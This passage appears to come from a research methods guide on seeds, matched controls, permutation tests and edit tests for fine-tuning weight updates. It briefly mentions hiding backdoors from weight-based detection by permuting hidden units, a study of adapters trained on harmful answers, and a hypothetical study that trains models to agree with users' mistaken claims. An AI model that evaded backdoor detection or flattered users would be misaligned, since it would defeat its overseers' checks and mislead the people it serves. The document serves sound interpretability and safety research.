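Steps 1 to 3 require no extra training. Researchers can confirm the base by computing the cosine between the two sets of weights separately for each matrix, because an average over the whole model can stay fairly high even if someone has reordered the units in a few layers. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from their weight-based methods by permuting hidden units. If some matrices have a cosine near zero and the rest are near 1, researchers should try to align the units before subtracting the weights.

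For step 2, researchers should keep the trained weights in fp32 and count how many did not change at all. They should run the same check on edited models. When Altaf scaled an update down very slightly and stored the result in bf16, rounding erased 88 percent of the intended change, so testing that model provides little evidence about the edit.

Hardware can also affect the measurements. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) mapped which internal features of Qwen3-1.7B tend to be active together, and compared the maps before and after fine-tuning. In their first analysis, the number of preference-trained models that had clearly moved away from the base rose with training, from none to two to all four. But they had built the base model's map on a different type of graphics processor from most of the other maps. When they built every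 map on the same type, the counts were three, one and three, and they withdrew the claim.

Step 3 is to compare the products BA, each multiplied by its scale α/r. Pulici and colleagues list a wrong scale among four errors that each gave them a clean but false result. The others were a default limit on training length, a leftover penalty on repeated words, and testing the adapters at a different precision than in training.

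### Repeating runs with a grid

Step 4 is to repeat the training with different starting values and data orders. Training every combination separates their effects. For LoRA, three starting matrices and three data orders give nine runs. Of the 36 pairs of runs, nine share a starting matrix, nine share a data order and 18 share neither.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the average cosine is 0.40 for pairs that share only the starting matrix, 0.15 for pairs that share only the data order, and 0.10 for pairs that share neither. The first two averages include the effect of the shared source, so only the third measures the repeatable component alone. If the effects add and the updates are equally long, the repeatable component accounts for 10 percent of an update's squared length, the starting matrix for another 30 percent, and the data order for 5 percent. The remaining 55 percent depends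 on the combination of starting matrix and data order or on chance in the hardware. Repeating one run exactly would measure the hardware's part.

Changing one source of randomness while holding the others fixed can be misleading without such a grid. *The FID Lottery* (2026) examined an image generator whose training also uses random noise. It reports that changing only this noise reproduced about 77 percent of the usual spread in image quality between seeds, and changing only the starting weights reproduced 67 percent. As variances, these are 59 and 45 percent, which add up to more than 100 percent even before counting data order. The sources interact, so starting weights that do well with one data order may do badly with another.

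A study should also report how many training examples its runs share. In Altaf's experiments, two code runs on Qwen that shared 6 percent of their examples had a cosine of 0.083. One of those runs had a cosine of 0.448 with a longer run that used 97 percent of the shorter run's examples. Claiming that a direction comes from code in general, and not from particular files, requires runs on separate samples.

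### Choosing noise and controls

Step 5 should use both of Altaf's kinds of random update for each matrix. The Gaussian kind suits comparisons of spectra, and the kind that keeps the real update's singular values is the better baseline for tests of directions and behaviour. For LoRA, the random updates should have the same rank as the real ones.

Step 6 is harder because the control has to differ from the studied run only in the content of interest. The best controls usually keep the prompts and change the answers, as Petrowitsch and colleagues' did. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned CLIP to recognise patterns in financial charts and found directions related to finance in the updates of 41 attention heads. For their control, they trained on the same images with generic captions instead of financial ones, and found no such directions.

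Training runs can't always be matched on both tokens and steps. Altaf gave all runs on a model the same number of training tokens, but the code examples were longer, so the code runs took fewer steps. Training on code for as many steps as on instructions raised the stable rank in Qwen from 9.4 to 11.4 percent of its maximum, a larger change than any difference between the original instruction, Wikipedia and code runs. In such cases, it is worth training one control matched on tokens and another matched on steps.

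Controls can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. Pulici and colleagues trained each adapter on one article. With that article in the prompt, the adapter answered questions much better than the base model, but an adapter trained on a different article achieved 82 percent of the same improvement. When the model had to recall the facts without the article, the adapter trained on a different article achieved only 2 percent of the improvement, with an interval that included zero. Most of the improvement in the first test therefore came from a general skill at answering questions about a text.

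One control run is not enough, because it may be an outlier. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared adapters trained on harmful answers with 104 controls trained on harmless answers to the same kinds of prompts. On its scale of misaligned behaviour, the harmful adapters shifted by 0.233 on average and the controls by −0.023. But one control, a Ministral model trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. Researchers who had run only that control might have concluded that harmful answers made no difference.

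Step 7 requires both cosine similarity and subspace overlap because subspace overlap ignores signs and strengths. The matched controls provide the reference value for each measure.

### Testing directions on unseen runs

For step 8, divide the seeds into two groups before looking at the results. Use one group to extract the direction and to choose the layers, the number of directions and any threshold. Then, without changing any of these, measure how well the direction matches each run in the other group.

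Even choosing which layers to compare can inflate a correlation if the same adapters are used for the choice and the test. Pulici and colleagues looked for the eight layers in which distances between adapters best matched distances in meaning between the adapters' articles. The correlation was 0.318 when they chose and tested the layers on the same adapters, and 0.296 when they tested them on held-out adapters. The inflation is usually larger with fewer runs or more options.

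### Testing edits

Researchers can test a weight update by removing it or by keeping only that update, and the two tests can give very different results. In Liao and colleagues' chart model, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 13.6 to 98.5 percent. Restoring the original value and output weights of the attention layers left accuracy at 98.5 percent, so the changes to those weights weren't necessary for the improvement. Keeping only those changes and undoing the rest of the fine-tuning gave 82.2 percent, so they were sufficient for most of the improvement, even though changes elsewhere could produce the same answers without them.

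Step 9 compares each edit with three substitutes:

- a random update with the same singular values as the edit;
- a shuffled contrast, which is the average difference between two groups of runs after mixing the trait and control labels;
- the whole original update, scaled to the size of the edited one.

The shuffled contrast is useful because it contains real training noise, which a Gaussian matrix lacks. Each substitute should be the same size as the edit in every matrix. Liao and colleagues compared the attention changes with ten random selections of the same number of weights in each layer. In all five settings, the attention changes reduced the loss more than any of the random selections did. But the selections could differ in total size, so part of the advantage may come from larger weight changes.

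Researchers should test every edit at several strengths, such as a quarter, half and all of the original size, and choose the final strength on separate examples. They should also measure more than accuracy. When Liao and colleagues restored the attention weights, the average gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class shrank in all five settings, even where accuracy didn't change. However, testing more strengths and measures produces more false positives. Altaf made about thirty comparisons of edits and notes that one interval barely excluding zero would be expected by chance.

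A claim that an edit has no side effects needs its own test, since a small study can easily miss a real side effect. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, recommend choosing the largest acceptable difference in advance. Researchers can then claim equivalence if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely within that margin. Knopov and Shvai applied this to two training methods whose detection scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two runs per method, the chance of establishing equivalence within 0.01 was about 3 percent. Even if the methods were identical, reaching 80 percent would take twelve runs per method.

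### The training run as the unit of analysis

Each training run gives only one independent observation of a training method, even if the model has 168 weight matrices. All the matrices in a run come from the same examples in the same order, so an accident early in training can affect every one of them.

Altaf's instruction runs on Qwen show the problem with treating layers as the unit of analysis. The cosine between two seeds was 0.189, and resampling the layers gave a 95 percent interval from 0.181 to 0.198. Altaf points out that this interval describes the spread over layers. It does not predict the cosine with a third run, which could easily fall outside it.

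Pairs of runs are not independent either. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and each run belongs to nine of them, so one unusual run changes nine cosines. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) counts 90 dependent comparisons as independent to illustrate the problem and estimates that this overstates the effective sample size about tenfold.

The jackknife gives a more honest standard error for an average between-seed cosine. Leave out one run with all its pairs, recompute the average, and repeat for each of the n runs. If θ₋ᵢ is the average without run i and θ̄ is the mean of these values, the standard error is

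√[ ((n − 1)/n) · Σ(θ₋ᵢ − θ̄)² ].

Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* to compare sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler components. With five seeds and ten pairs, the standard error was 0.0038 from the choice of seeds and 0.0018 from the choice of test documents. An interval based only on the documents would have been much too narrow for a claim about new seeds.

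More test examples can't make up for too few runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) studied agents that play a game on many maps. It divides the variance of an average score over n runs, m maps and r attempts per map into three parts:

σ²_run/n + σ²_run×map/(nm) + σ²_attempt/(nmr).

Here the set of maps is fixed, and the middle part arises because some runs do better on particular maps. Adding maps or attempts shrinks the last two parts but does not change σ²_run/n. The same is true of questions in a language benchmark.

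### Permuting labels across runs

A permutation test can show whether trait and control runs differ without assuming that pairs or matrices are independent:

1. Compute the average cosine between runs in the same arm, minus the average cosine between runs in different arms.
2. Reassign the labels "trait" and "control" among the runs at random, keeping the number in each arm.
3. Repeat the whole analysis with the new labels.
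4. Count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

Each relabelling moves a whole run, with all its matrices and cosines, which preserves the dependence between them. Shuffling individual cosines would destroy that dependence. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), which deals with repeated measurements of people, proves that such a test stays valid even if the analysis uses the labels to select or tune something, as long as it repeats those steps for every relabelling.

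The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. Swapping the names of the two arms doesn't change the gap, so with n runs in each arm the smallest possible p-value is 2·n!·n!/(2n)!. That is 1/3 for two runs per arm, 1/10 for three and 1/35 for four. With three runs per arm, the p-value therefore can't fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, however large the difference is.

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned versions has a stricter limit. Chen and colleagues proved that with k runs, this comparison alone can't guarantee a false-positive chance below 1/(k + 1). In their experiment, the maps from four supervised runs were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, while each was at least 0.057 from the base model's map. The average gap was nearly 18 times the standard deviation of the distances between runs. Even so, if the base were just another run, the chance that it would be the odd one out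 among the five models could be as high as 1/5. They rely instead on the size of the effect, its recurrence in a second model and a comparison with four preference-trained runs.

A small p-value shows that the arms differ, but only the quality of the controls can show that the trait is the reason.

### A hypothetical study

Suppose a researcher trains ten copies of a model to agree with users' mistaken claims, and ten control copies on the same prompts with answers that politely correct the user. All 20 runs use different seeds, and every weight update has length 1. The average cosine similarity is 0.10 between updates from the same group and 0.06 between updates from different groups.

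Let μ_T and μ_C be the repeatable components of the two arms. Under the signal-plus-noise model, each has squared length 0.10, and their dot product is 0.06. The true contrast between the arms is c = μ_T − μ_C, and its squared length is

‖c‖² = 0.10 + 0.10 − 2 · 0.06 = 0.08.

Subtracting one control run from one trait run gives a vector with squared length

1 + 1 − 2 · 0.06 = 1.88.

Of this, 0.08 comes from the true contrast and 1.80 from the noise of the two runs. Two such differences that share no runs therefore have an expected cosine of 0.08/1.88, or about 0.043. Each difference has a cosine of only 0.21 with c.

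Averaging ten differences leaves c unchanged and cuts the noise from 1.80 to 0.18. The cosine of the average with the true contrast is then

√(0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18)) ≈ 0.55.

Reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 96 runs in each arm. Fewer may be enough just to show that the arms differ, but ten are too few to treat the average as a precise estimate of the trait.

The controls help more than extra trait runs could. Averaging an unlimited number of trait runs without controls would give μ_T, whose cosine with c is 0.45. Ten trait runs with ten controls give a higher cosine, because subtracting the controls removes much of the weight change that fine-tuning on these prompts causes with or without the trait.

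Step 8 is important. If the researcher averages nine differences and compares the result with the tenth, the expected cosine is 0.11. If the average also includes the tenth difference, the expected cosine rises to 0.37, because the average then contains some of that difference's own noise. Including it would give an expected cosine of 0.32 even if the trait had no effect on the weights.

To test whether the trait direction causes the behaviour, the researcher can add the average contrast to the base model. About 69 percent of the contrast's squared length is noise, so a change in behaviour might come from the noise. To check this, the researcher can make a shuffled contrast with the same amount of noise by averaging five trait and five control runs and subtracting the average of the other ten. The subtraction cancels the trait and leaves only noise. If the trait direction is responsible,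 the shuffled contrast, scaled to the same size as the real one, should change the behaviour much less.

### Pairing runs on the same seed

The researcher could instead train one trait run and one control run with each seed. The two runs then share their starting values and data order, so subtracting one from the other removes the part of the noise they have in common.

Suppose that, in the same hypothetical study, trait and control runs with the same seed have a cosine of 0.60. The repeatable components contribute 0.06 of this, and shared noise contributes the other 0.54. Pairing runs by seed reduces the squared length of their difference from 1.88 to 2 − 1.20 = 0.80. Two paired differences from different seeds have an expected cosine of 0.10, and the average of ten has a cosine of about 0.73 with the true contrast, compared with 0.55 without pairing.

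But most of the 0.60 comes from the seed, so that value is not evidence that the two training methods teach the same thing. Nikolich and colleagues found nearly identical updates for two losses at one seed, and the shared seed may explain that similarity too.

Even a few same-seed pairs can distort an average. Ten seeds give 100 combinations of a trait run and a control run, ten of which share a seed. Including those ten raises the average cosine between the arms from 0.06 to 0.114, which is higher than the 0.10 within each arm, so runs would seem more similar across arms than within them. Researchers can avoid this by using same-seed pairs to estimate the contrast and different-seed pairs to measure agreement.

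Every trait run also needs its own control run. Subtracting one control from all ten trait runs would raise the expected cosine between the differences from 0.043 to 0.52. Khan and colleagues' comparison of Laya's recipes has the same problem.

Using the same seed doesn't guarantee that two runs have the same noise. If their datasets have different lengths, the same seed may shuffle them differently, so saving and reusing the prompt order is safer. The computing environment can also matter. Sun and colleagues compared random and gradient-selected weights only within a computing session because the scores drifted between sessions.

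With paired data, the permutation test must swap labels only within each pair. For n pairs there are 2ⁿ relabellings, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is about 0.06 for five pairs and 0.03 for six. Random selection caused less forgetting in all seven of Sun and colleagues' pairs. If the methods were equivalent, all seven pairs would favour the same method with probability 2/128, or about 0.016. Because pairing allows fewer relabellings, it needs more seeds to reach a given threshold, but each seed usually gives a much more precise estimate.

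### Which controls each claim needs

| Claim | Steps | What the results must show |
|---|---|---|
| "Training changed the model" | 1, 2, 5 | With the correct base, the change exceeds rounding; if the claim is about behaviour, outputs change too |
| "This direction recurs" | 1–5, 7, 8 | The direction appears in unseen runs with new starting values and data orders |
| "It is specific to the trait" | 1–8 | The contrast with matched controls recurs and exceeds the values from permuted labels |
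| "It causes the behaviour" | 1–3, 5, 6, 9 | Adding or removing it changes the behaviour more than the substitutes do, with limited side effects |
| "It holds across base models" | All that the original claim needs, for each base | The result recurs in several independently pretrained models |

These claims don't build on one another in sequence. An update can cause a behaviour in its own model without recurring across seeds, so the fourth row includes repeated runs only for claims about the training method in general. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, the weight differences agreed poorly between seeds, but accuracies varied by only a few tenths of a percentage point when the researchers used the three sets of fine-tuned models to transfer or remove tasks. A direction can also recur in every run without affecting the behaviour of interest.

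For a claim about base models, the sample size is the number of independent pretraining runs, so a hundred fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint count as a sample of one. Researchers can compare the effects of updates without aligning the models by measuring those effects on the same inputs, but this supports a claim only about the effects, not about a shared direction in the weights.

### A minimum version for few runs

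The full protocol is practical for small models. Altaf's supervised runs on models with 360 million and 500 million weights took between 1.3 and 3.7 hours each on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Eight such runs, four for each arm, would take between 10 and 30 hours. For large models, even a second run may require a lot of compute.

A reasonable minimum is four runs, with one trait run and one control run at each of two seeds. The second seed should change both the starting values and the data order. Steps 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 apply as usual because they need no more training. For step 8, researchers should extract the contrast from each seed and test it on the other seed's model. For step 9, they should test the edit at two or three strengths against random updates and a scaled version of the whole update. The most informative figures are the cosine between the two paired differences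 and the effect of one seed's contrast on the other seed's model.

Four runs can expose a large mistake. If the trait update is nearly the same as the control update at both seeds, or if a random update has the same effect as the edit, the original claim is doubtful. The four runs can also serve as a pilot to estimate how many runs a larger study needs. Knopov and Shvai advise using an upper confidence limit for the variance in that calculation, because a pilot's own estimate is often too low and leads to a study that is too small.

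A researcher with a single training run can still make claims about that one model, such as that removing an update removes a behaviour. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes one design that also allows comparisons within a run, which treats individual documents as the experimental units. For example, a researcher could include a random half of 200 invented facts in the training data and test whether the model knows those facts better than the others. This estimates the average effect of including a fact. However, all the facts share the same weights, so learning one can affect another, and the run still produces only one weight difference.

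The four-run version cannot establish statistical significance, since the smallest possible p-value for two pairs is 0.5. One unusual control would distort half of the evidence. Four runs also can't separate the effect of starting values from that of data order, or reveal whether runs fall into groups as Juneja and colleagues' BERT models did. They can't show that a difference is absent or that a result holds for another base model. A study of this size should report its four updates individually and describe any pattern as a hypothesis to test with further runs.
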